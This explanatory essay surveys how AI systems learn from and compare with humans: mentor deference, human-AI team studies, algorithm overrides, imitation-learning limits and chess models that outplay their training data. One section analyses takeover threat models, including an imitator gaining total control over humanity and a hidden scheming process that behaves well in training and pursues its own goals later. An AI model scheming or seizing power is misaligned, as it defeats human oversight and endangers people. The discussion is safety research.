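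The guarantee sets only a minimum for the agent's performance, so the agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, so she averages 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic its designers make it, so it earns more than she does.

The AI can outperform its mentor because it sees the rewards. It learns what is safe to try from the mentor's choices and what works from the results. Christiano's Arthur relies only on its predictions of Hugh's approval. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an AI that defers only about what to try next can gain ability from sources other than its overseer.

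The agent's caution limits how much it can improve on its mentor, though. For any event that has never happened, its beliefs include a model in which everything is normal until the event occurs, and reward is zero from then on. If the agent is pessimistic enough to take that model seriously, it avoids causing the event. Cohen and Hutter show that, for a broad class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause one. Under similar conditions, it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. Such a chess program could stop making its mentor's occasional blunders, but it wouldn't find a brilliant move that she would never play.

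Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe Mentee, an agent less cautious than the pessimistic one. Mentee defers to its mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's next few actions, measured by how much its beliefs would change. Because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it defers less and less over time. Like the pessimistic agent, it is guaranteed to perform at least as well as its mentor in the long run.

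The researchers tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and others were traps, where an agent lost 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor while deferring to it on only 6.7% of steps. Three agents designed to explore for themselves until they behaved optimally did worse, because they explored until they fell into traps. Outperforming a mentor who wanders at random is not very impressive, but Mentee needed the mentor only to avoid the traps, which would have been ruinous to discover by trial and error, and could learn the rest itself.

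Cohen and colleagues list simpler rules for when a learning machine should ask for help, such as when the best and worst available actions look about equally good, when a very low reward is likely, or when the situation resembles nothing the machine knows. In other schemes, a teacher watches and steps in when she likes. The researchers prefer this if the teacher can recognise danger as it arises, but they doubt that she always can. A person may avoid some disasters only because the steps leading to them are too complicated to take by accident, and she may not recognise those steps when a machine takes them. In such cases, asking her what she would do is safer than asking her to veto the machine's proposals.

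### Experiments with human-AI teams

These models assume that people and machines combine their knowledge sensibly. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to check how well people and machines combine their knowledge in practice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the AI was deferring. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

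Teams of humans and AI outperformed humans working alone, as this view predicts, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But on average they did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, with an effect size of 0.23.

The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, discussed in the analysis, found both patterns with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. The last column of the table shows how often the person, the AI or both would have been right if their errors were independent.

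| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

With the birds, the team did almost as well as if it had always chosen the better of the two judgments. With the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, and involving them made the results worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the machine. If that is right, it is a serious problem for having AI defer to people who are much less capable than it is.

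People may also pay less attention as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to argue that a better AI gives its human partner less reason to make an effort, so improving the AI can make the team perform worse. An overseer's error rate would then depend partly on the AI's quality, whereas the simple off-switch calculation treats it as fixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that both laypeople and public servants tended to override algorithms in harmful ways. It also reported that explaining the algorithm to them generally did not help.

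Most of that evidence predates current AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and read experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers warn that the agents can make mistakes and that their own checks of the agents' work were small.

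Even so, the two analyses' results are strikingly similar given that they share almost no studies. More capable AI has evidently not made people much better at deciding when to rely on it. Teams did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the supplier example, where handing over the hard orders worked better than a veto on all of them. However, the link between dividing the task and better results is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis found just three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to establish a benefit.

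### Overrides at work

Studies of real organisations give a better idea of what human discretion adds. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found the opposite in a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly assigned analysts to receive cases either from managers or from an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, which the algorithm did not do. The managers knew something useful that the algorithm was not using, so they could outperform it without being better than a computer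 at scheduling in general.

The problem, then, is to get people to intervene when they have such knowledge and otherwise leave the algorithm alone. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tried limiting the number of interventions. They ran a randomised field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer whose algorithm decides how much stock to put in each of more than 59,000 vending machines. Some workers could not change the algorithm's quantities, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

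Free overrides cut stock by 1.95%, but they also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, overrides cut stock by 1.28% without hurting sales, because the workers chose better products to override. The same workers who did worse with complete freedom thus modestly improved on the algorithm alone. The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing, where workers on site may well know things that past sales data don't show.

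## The view that imitating people stops near human level

Many researchers expect an AI trained purely by imitation to end up about as capable as the people it copied, even though it needs nobody's approval after training. Their simplest reason is that training rewards the AI for predicting what people do, whether or not they do it well.

### What the training objective rewards

An imitation learner gives a probability to every action a person might take next, and training raises the probability of the actions people actually took. The usual measure of failure is the log loss, which is the average of ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the person's real choice. If people choose action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), the average loss splits into two sums:

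Σ *p*(*a*) ln(1/*q*(*a*)) = Σ *p*(*a*) ln(1/*p*(*a*)) + Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)).

The first sum on the right depends only on how varied people's choices are, so the model can't change it. The second sum is never negative, and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every action. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the human proportions exactly.

In the earlier chess position, 60 of 100 club players took the pawn, 30 brought out the knight and 10 retreated the rook, and these moves won 30%, 55% and 70% of the time. The players therefore won 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 41.5% of their games. A model that matches their proportions has a loss of 0.90, and it also wins 41.5% if it picks moves at those same frequencies rather than by low-temperature sampling. A model that gave the rook retreat a probability of 98% and the other two moves 1% each would win 69%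 of its games, but its loss would be 4.15, so further training would push it back towards the players' mistakes.

The same holds for whole tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, it proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

*D*² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/*n*.

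Here *D*² measures how far the learner's distribution of complete runs is from the demonstrator's, *n* is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) the learner selects from. With a million candidate policies and δ at 1%, the bound is about 0.037 after 1,000 demonstrations and 0.0037 after 10,000. Two players with the same distribution of complete games have the same average score under any scoring rule. More data therefore brings the learner's average score closer to the demonstrator's, but the bound does not imply that the learner will surpass the demonstrator.

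On this view, the limit is the skill of the demonstrator, who could be a world champion. A perfect copy would only match that skill, and real copies have flaws.

### Small errors over long tasks

A learner that copies well in familiar situations can still do badly on a long task, because its own mistakes take it into situations the demonstrator never faced. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a learner that errs with probability ε at each step of an *H*-step task until its first error, then fails every step after it. The chance that the first error comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and the learner then fails *H* − *t* + 1 steps, including step *t*. When ε*H* is small, the expected number of failed steps is roughly ε*H*²/2, so it grows with the square of the task's length.

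With an error rate of 1%, such a learner loses about half a step on a 10-step task, 2 steps on a 20-step task and 37 steps on a 100-step task. A learner that could recover immediately would lose only 0.1, 0.2 and 1 step on the same tasks.

The 2020 paper also shows that, in the worst case, letting the learner question the demonstrator during training doesn't improve on this. The 2024 bound doesn't contain *H* explicitly, but ln|Π| grows in proportion to *H* if the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step, because each extra step multiplies the number of candidate policies. The two results are therefore compatible. Long tasks are much easier to copy when one rule covers all the steps.

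The problem can be far worse for physical movement. The actions of a robot arm or a car vary continuously, so a learner's copy is nearly always slightly off, and in an unstable system a slight deviation grows. A deviation that grows by 10% a step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner copies the demonstrator very accurately in the situations the demonstrator encounters and even if the demonstrations are infinitely long.

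These are worst cases. People who write down their reasoning often notice and correct their mistakes, and a model that imitates such text can learn to do the same. Still, compounding errors are a reason to expect imitators to fall short of their demonstrators on long tasks.

### A good copy would not take over the world

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) bases a safety argument on this limit. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. An AI that gained such control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, so training it to imitate people better makes that outcome less likely.

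Most of the article, which appeared in *AI Magazine*, answers six arguments that an imitator might do it anyway. One, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore conclude that its demonstrators were acting optimally, and then outdo them. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data, and that a model in which people behave like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one in which they always behave like people. Nobody could assemble a training set of purely optimal human actions either, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

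The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a different route, in which a text imitator infers that it is partway through a story about a superintelligent machine and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the story would have a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the world. The author could write that the machine succeeds, but the text wouldn't contain a plan that works outside the story.

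Cohen and Hutter give a similar answer to the worry that a scheming process could develop inside the imitator, copy people faithfully during training, and pursue its own goals later. During training, this process only passes along the output of whatever part actually imitates people. A constant signal would do that equally well, so they expect training to gradually remove the scheming process, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

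Vasco Grilo (2024) had shared an earlier version under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but not its reasoning. Barnett wrote that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, which is no evidence of what people would do with the ability. In his view, if imitators are safe, it's because imitation won't make them very powerful. He thought this was a weak reason to recommend imitation, since there are countless ways to make an AI safe by limiting what it can do, and he doubted that anyone could rely on such limits in the long run.

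Grilo replied that most people stop wanting more power at some point, and that a good imitator would copy this. He thought very few people would want ten trillion dollars without others' broad consent. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten did.

Barnett has the stronger argument here. Human records contain plenty of evidence of how people use ordinary amounts of power but none of how they would use unlimited power, so a model trained on those records would have to extrapolate. The safety argument therefore depends on imitators having limited ability, and it weakens the more they can surpass the people they learned from. Cohen and Hutter don't apply this argument to systems that developers train by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible, which they consider dangerous.

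### Can a frozen model copy somebody who is learning?

People keep learning, however. A 15-year-old can become a world expert in 20 years, and over a few thousand years people invented writing, mathematics and science without a teacher to copy. If an imitator could copy that ability to keep learning, human level would hardly be a limit. Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that an imitator can't copy this ability.

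Byrnes asks the reader to imagine training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. The training data covers the Q network's play in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. The experimenters then freeze the transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, and have it generate another ten million moves, one at a time. The real Q network would keep improving. Byrnes predicts that the frozen transformer would not, and that it would never play in ways wildly better than anything in its training data.

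Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator would succeed. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of its data, would find the Q network's learning algorithm and run it. But no real computer could carry out this method. A transformer can only find the best imitation among the calculations its fixed layers can perform, and here it must use temporary values to stand in for millions of changes to another network's weights. Byrnes says that in practice the only way to find out where those millions of updates lead is to perform them, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

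On this view, a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the learning that happens in between, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field absent from its training data. Byrnes grants that it might imitate a minute of anyone's learning, mainly because people don't learn much in a minute.

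His reason is that a transformer has limited depth. It computes each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers, and nothing travels back down within that pass. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps of understanding can build on one another.

Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then included textbooks on the subject in the finished model's input. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to answer hard questions that the books don't cover or to extend the subject. To understand eigenvectors, it must already understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and it has to work through the whole chain again for every token it writes. A student would be just as baffled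 on her first day, but her brain changes as she reads, and within weeks she understands the same sentences.

Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes thinks the predicted result fits what people see in practice, where developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data and models do worst in private codebases full of interlocking parts that appear nowhere on the internet. He also cited mathematicians' reports that language models had not produced useful new concepts, but this support is weaker since the AI mathematics of autumn 2026.

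### Notes, stored activations and other replies

One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a model doesn't have to do all its thinking in one pass. It writes tokens and reads them back, so what its top layers work out can feed back into its bottom layers. It could write notes about where to look the next time it meets a certain kind of bug, or an explanation of matrices that suits the way it reads. A transformer also stores intermediate results, called activations, for the text it has already processed, and later passes can use them. The commenter thought these could do much the same job as updated weights.

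Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook for the model to read with the same weights as before. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors to it in one pass, its own notes can't either. Another commenter objected that the stored activations from lower layers contain little understanding, and that only the upper layers of a later pass can use the richer ones from higher layers, after that pass has done most of its own processing.

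The first commenter conceded that current models are bad at this, but argued that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations fitted to its own lower layers, detect when one isn't working and try another. That would be messy and inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. This reply seems a strong objection to the word "can't". Byrnes's premise is that no possible text would work, which is a strong claim about networks nobody has built yet, and it rests more on intuition than on measurement.

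Other commenters blamed the problem on transformers rather than imitation. In a single pass, a transformer can simulate only about as many successive learning updates as it has layers, whatever it was trained to do. A network that carries a large internal state from step to step has no such restriction. One commenter built a tiny example, a recurrent network that imitated a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. After training on runs of 50 steps, it kept learning sensibly up to step 100, though the method it copied only needs to keep a running tally for each machine. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion-number state could in principle imitate a billion changing weights, but he doesn't believe that training would ever find such a solution.

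Researchers have tried to get this result with transformers by training them on records of other programs' progress. Byrnes objects that the experiments don't distinguish learning a task from learning how to learn. Suppose a man watches his friend take twenty attempts to beat a monster in a video game, then beats it himself in two. He has learned how to beat the monster, but he may not have learned how to learn. A cleaner test would be to end the recordings well before the other program stopped improving, then see whether the transformer went on to outplay everything it had seen. A commenter who had offered one paper as a counterexample conceded, after rereading a graph, that the paper didn't show this. The test sounds inexpensive to run, and a clear positive result would badly weaken Byrnes's case.

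Developers could also let a deployed model's weights change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that a model loses whatever it works out during a conversation once the conversation ends, and suggests that methods for writing such lessons into the weights may be closer than people assume. Byrnes leaves open whether anyone will build a system that truly keeps learning this way, but he believes a closed group of language models could not come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. If such a system worked, he says, its continued learning would come from the program that collects new data and updates the weights, not from imitating people.

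His conclusion is therefore narrow. He warns readers not to infer that language models are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence, and he takes no position in the post on how much of the ability of today's leading systems comes from imitation. A system also doesn't need to learn much on the job if it already knows enough. In his view, a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. The commenter who had suggested notes argued similarly that AI research has so many easy improvements left that a model might automate the work with the concepts it already has.

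### Error floors under human supervision

Byrnes's argument concerns the learner. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, looks instead at what information reaches it. Each question *X* has a right answer *Y*\*, and the learner sees only a human signal *S*, such as a label, a rating or a demonstration, that depends on both. The learner chooses the function that fits *S* best. Let γ be the smallest amount by which any best-fitting function's true error exceeds the lowest true error possible. The theorem states that, with unlimited data and perfect training,

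lim inf (true error − lowest possible true error) ≥ γ > 0.

Besides perfect training, the argument mainly assumes that all the learner's information about *Y*\* comes through people, and that the function that best fits the human signal differs from the function that best fits the truth. The conclusion follows almost entirely from the second assumption. If the best fit to human answers is wrong by at least γ, a learner that finds that fit is also wrong by at least γ. The main question is therefore how often people's answers are wrong in a way that more data can't fix.

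Suppose chess teachers who judge how far White is ahead all overrate White by half a pawn, and each also makes random errors with a variance of 1. Their average squared error is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25. A learner trained on enough of their judgments averages out the random errors but keeps the shared bias, so its squared error approaches 0.25, and more data from the same teachers can't bring it below that. Without the shared bias, its error would approach zero, even though every teacher makes mistakes.

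The example also shows that the theorem's error floor need not be near human level. The learner cannot get below its floor, yet its squared error is a fifth of the average teacher's. A positive floor rules out perfection, but a system well short of perfection can still outperform everyone who taught it.

A related result in the same paper describes a limit that is harder to avoid. If two possible correct answers would produce the same human signal, no learner can tell from that signal which one is correct. Suppose chess teachers give identical marks to sound and unsound sacrifices, and 70% of those sacrifices are sound. A learner that sees only the marks must be wrong about at least 30% of them.

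The error floor falls if the learner gets a signal with information about the right answer that people didn't supply, and it disappears if this extra signal is enough to determine the answer. Running a program to see whether it works and looking up a fact both provide such a signal. The outputs of another model trained on the same human data can reduce noise but add no fundamentally new information.

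Rodriguez Dominguez tested this with pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. A score based on human judgment alone picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Giving a checker's verdict a quarter of the weight raised this to 86.8%, equal weights raised it to 98.3%, and the checker alone scored 100%. But the checker compared each solution with the answer key, so its perfect score was guaranteed. His tests on real human preferences are even weaker evidence about limits, because the models trained on human labels alone chose correctly only 40% to 44% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance. The mathematics is useful for describing what extra information can do, but the experiments add little to it.

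### A robot that stopped improving

A robotics study gives better evidence that imitation can level off. Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The demonstrator was a scripted program, not a person, so the researchers could generate as many demonstrations as they liked. They generated 150,000, each in a different scene, totaling about 650 hours of robot experience. They discarded runs in which the script couldn't find a path or a workable grasp, or ran out of time.

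| Training | Success in 100 new simulated scenes |
|---|---|
| Imitation, 5,000 demonstrations | 40% |
| Imitation, 50,000 demonstrations | 67% |
| Imitation, 150,000 demonstrations | 67% |
| Imitation, 150,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 83% |

Tripling the number of demonstrations from 50,000 brought no improvement. Rayyan and colleagues trace this to information the script had and the robot lacked. The script read the bowl's exact position from the simulator and kept track of which phase it was in (reach, descend, close or lift). The robot saw only its camera images and the state of its own body, one moment at a time, and had to infer when the script would have moved on to the next phase. It often moved on too early and grasped at the bowl while it was nearby but still out of reach.

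The usual fix for compounding errors is to let the learner act, then ask the demonstrator what it would have done in the situations the learner got into. That wouldn't have worked here, because the script's answers would still have depended on a phase the robot couldn't see. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding the robot only for fetching the bowl, and it learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach. On a physical robot, success rose from 57% to 73%, though the size of that gain is uncertain because each version had only 30 trials.

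Nearly all the improvement came at the handover from walking to grasping, where the hidden phase mattered most. When the simulated robot started next to the bowl, its success rate barely changed, from 75% to 79%. This supports the researchers' explanation, but they acknowledge that a robot with a short memory of recent images could probably have inferred some of the phase. The plateau is therefore specific to this demonstrator and learner, and a better-designed learner might have levelled off at a higher level.

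Human records have the same kind of gap. A doctor's notes leave out much of what she saw and felt while examining the patient, and a published proof usually omits the failed attempts that led to it. A model that imitates these records has to fill in what is missing, and more records of the same kind may not supply it.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, draw the broadest conclusion from limits of this kind. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that new theorems and technologies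 are by definition not in that data. They give no figures for the first claim. The second is true, but a system trained on human data might still derive a new theorem from old ones, as mathematicians do.

Silver and Sutton's more interesting argument is about where rewards come from. In ordinary human feedback, an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. They call this prejudgement and say it usually sets an impenetrable ceiling on performance, because the system can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. In the chess position, a system trained on a teacher's ratings never learns the rook retreat if the teacher finds the move timid. They would instead use grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the system acts, such as exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate and sleep for a health adviser, or the strength of a new material.

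People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and says it was delicious is reporting a result, whereas a pastry chef who approves the recipe after reading it is predicting one. The ceiling therefore depends on whether people judge before or after they see the result. A system could learn indefinitely from verdicts given afterward without inheriting people's mistaken expectations. This works less well when results take decades to appear or are disastrous, which is when people would most like to approve an action beforehand.

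Silver and Sutton also consider what imitation would have produced in the past. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without a similar way to test ideas against the world, they argue, a system becomes an echo chamber for existing knowledge. One could reply that the people who made those advances had also learned mostly from their predecessors, so a good enough imitation of a scientist, given a laboratory, would also run experiments and revise its views. That reply assumes the imitator can copy the scientist's ability to learn, which Byrnes denies.

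In their proposal, human wishes still shape the reward. A user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a separate network turns it into a reward built from measurements like heart rate and steps taken. The user then says how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the reward. A small amount of human judgment would thus direct a large amount of learning, without anyone judging each step. AlphaProof, their main example from mathematics, started with about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

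Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, now trains its systems by reinforcement learning with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The FetchMan results suggest why most developers still begin with imitation. When Rayyan and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the robot that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations, its success rate stayed around 40% and never rose above 42%, because it succeeded too rarely to learn much.

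## The view that learning from many people can beat every one of them

A language model learns from millions of people who know different things and make different mistakes, so it may produce better work than any one of them could. Cunningham, who distinguished the four grades of "superhuman", describes five ways this could happen: less noise, specialisation, interpolation, better priors and tacit knowledge.

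### Cunningham's five mechanisms

The simplest case is noise: people give different answers to the same question, and one person's answer may change from day to day. The squared error of the averaged answer is never larger than people's average squared error, so a model that consistently gives the averaged answer does at least as well as the typical person. Such a model meets the weak grade and also the medium grade, whose benchmark is the averaged answer itself. It meets the strong grade, which requires doing at least as well as the best single person, only if people's errors cancel well enough.

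Specialisation helps because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the likely answer to a question will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. Cunningham imagines a program that learns to recognise tumours from several radiologists, with a paediatric radiologist labelling the children's scans and a veterinary one labelling the animals'. It could beat each of them over the whole collection, which is the strong grade, but it could at most match the best person on each question, which is the super-strong benchmark. The mechanism fails when the least knowledgeable people write the most. The same model answers questions about astrology like an astrologer, and in 2023 GPT-4 listed the traits of Virgos as if they were facts.

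Interpolation means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them can. Cunningham shows this with a small algebraic model, which also applies to house prices. Suppose every house in a town costs a basic amount, plus a fixed sum for a garage and another for a sea view. Ann has seen only houses with a view, which cost 370,000 with a garage and 330,000 without. Ben has seen only houses with a garage, which cost 370,000 with a view and 270,000 without. Ann knows that a garage adds 40,000 and Ben knows that a view adds 100,000, but neither of them can price a house without a garage or a view. A model that learned from both can calculate that price as 370,000 − 40,000 − 100,000 = 230,000. Interpolation can therefore reach the super-strong grade, because the model correctly answers a question that everyone it learned from would get wrong.

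Real examples are less clear-cut. Cunningham mentions Shakespearean sonnets about a particular episode of a television show, which arguably no person could write. He also notes that GPT-3 was fairly good at Catalan, although only 0.02% of its training text was in that language. The model could presumably answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. As of 2023, he had not found a crisp question that a language model could answer accurately but no human could.

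The house calculation works only if the values of a garage and a view can be added together. Assumptions like this, which a learner brings to its data, are called priors. A model with better priors than people could find patterns they had missed. Suppose a model learns from astronomers' records of Venus, which contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would repeat the astronomers' mistake. But if given the beginning of a log entry for that date, it would predict the recorded observation, and might get it right. A model with better priors can therefore reach the super-strong grade too, though perhaps only with the right prompt. Cunningham knew of no clear case in language models, but he pointed to research from the 1950s onward in which simple statistical formulas beat clinical experts at judgments based on a few cues.

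The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people can use but not explain. A woman may recognise a persuasive slogan but be unable to say what makes it persuasive or write one herself. A model that has learned to predict her reactions can search thousands of candidates for the slogan she would find most persuasive. Cunningham thinks this can also reach the super-strong grade, and suggests that image generators do something similar when they use a learned ability to match pictures with captions to make new pictures.

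### Why choosing the most likely answer helps

Noise reduction has the most exact theory. *Transcendence* considers *k* demonstrators, which the paper calls experts even when they are weak. The probability that demonstrator *i* gives output *y* to input *x* is *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). Every input is equally likely to go to any of them, so an imitator with unlimited data learns their average,

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*).

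Let *R*(*f*) be the average reward that *f* earns on a test. Transcendence means that the trained model earns more than the best demonstrator:

*R*(model) > max over *i* of *R*(*fᵢ*).

A model that samples from *f̄* can't outperform the best demonstrator, because its reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This is another version of the argument for a human limit.

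Lowering the temperature changes the result. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches zero the model almost always picks its most likely output. The theorem is that a model beats every demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most likely output. This requires the crowd's most common answers to be better, on average over the test, than its best member's.

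Suppose three chess players each find the right move in two thirds of positions, and each blunders in a different third. In every position, two of the three play the right move, so a model that samples from the mixture of their moves is right two thirds of the time, the same as each player. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 raises the odds of the right move from 2:1 to 4:1, so the model is right 80% of the time. At 0.25 the odds are 16:1, or about 94%. If the model always takes the most likely move, it is always right, because the other two players outvote every blunder.

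If all three players instead make the same blunder in the same third of positions, the mixture gives that blunder a probability of 1 in those positions. Changing the temperature can't alter this, so the model is still right only two thirds of the time. Partial overlap can be just as bad. If two players make the same blunder in one third of positions and the other player blunders in another third, the vote corrects only the other player's mistakes, and the model is again right two thirds of the time.

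A low temperature can also make an imitator play worse. In the earlier position where most club players fell into a trap, always choosing the most popular move would cut its win rate from 41.5% to 30%.

The vote also works with a single player's moves if his mistakes are random. If a player chooses a random move 60% of the time and the best move otherwise, then in a position with 30 legal moves he plays the best move 42% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. An imitator that always picks his most frequent move therefore plays perfectly.

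The right answer also doesn't need a majority. Suppose 100 players each know the best move in their own 1% of positions and move at random elsewhere. With 30 legal moves, the mixture gives the best move a probability of 4.3% and every other move 3.3%. The best move is still the most likely, but the model would need a lot of data to detect so small a difference. The proof avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data. It also assumes that all the players face the same positions, which real players never do after the first fifteen moves or so.

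### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

*Transcendence* tested the theory by training small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, on games that people played on the chess site Lichess between January and October 2023. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models read the moves and the result as plain text, character by character, without seeing the board or being told the rules. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of the engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

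At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 (the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000). At a temperature of 1, this advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature the researchers tried.

The researchers then studied how lower temperatures had helped, using 100 games between the model trained on the weakest players and Stockfish at its lowest level. The table's estimated chances of winning and move rankings also come from Stockfish.

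| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain averaged about two percentage points per move but was concentrated in a few positions, where it could exceed five points. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and a vote helps at that point if other players of the same strength would not have made the same mistake.

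The researchers blame the failure at 1500 on a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In the games, moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. But this measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. All three models were also equally small and played without being given the board position, so 1500 may have been about the best this design could do.

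Maia, a chess program that predicts human moves, has a different design but shows a similar pattern. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out each other's idiosyncratic mistakes. Maia still makes many human blunders. When a person makes a terrible one, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

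The Maia team wrote that every version plays above the level of its training games, but later Lichess ratings only partly support this. The 1100 version has been rated 1510 in rapid chess and the 1500 version 1662, a much smaller gain. The 1900 version has been rated 1686 in blitz, well below the players it copied. Rapid and blitz ratings are separate scales, so the comparison is rough, but the benefit of pooling seems to shrink as the players improve. Strong players calculate before they move, and a vote over their moves doesn't reproduce that calculation.

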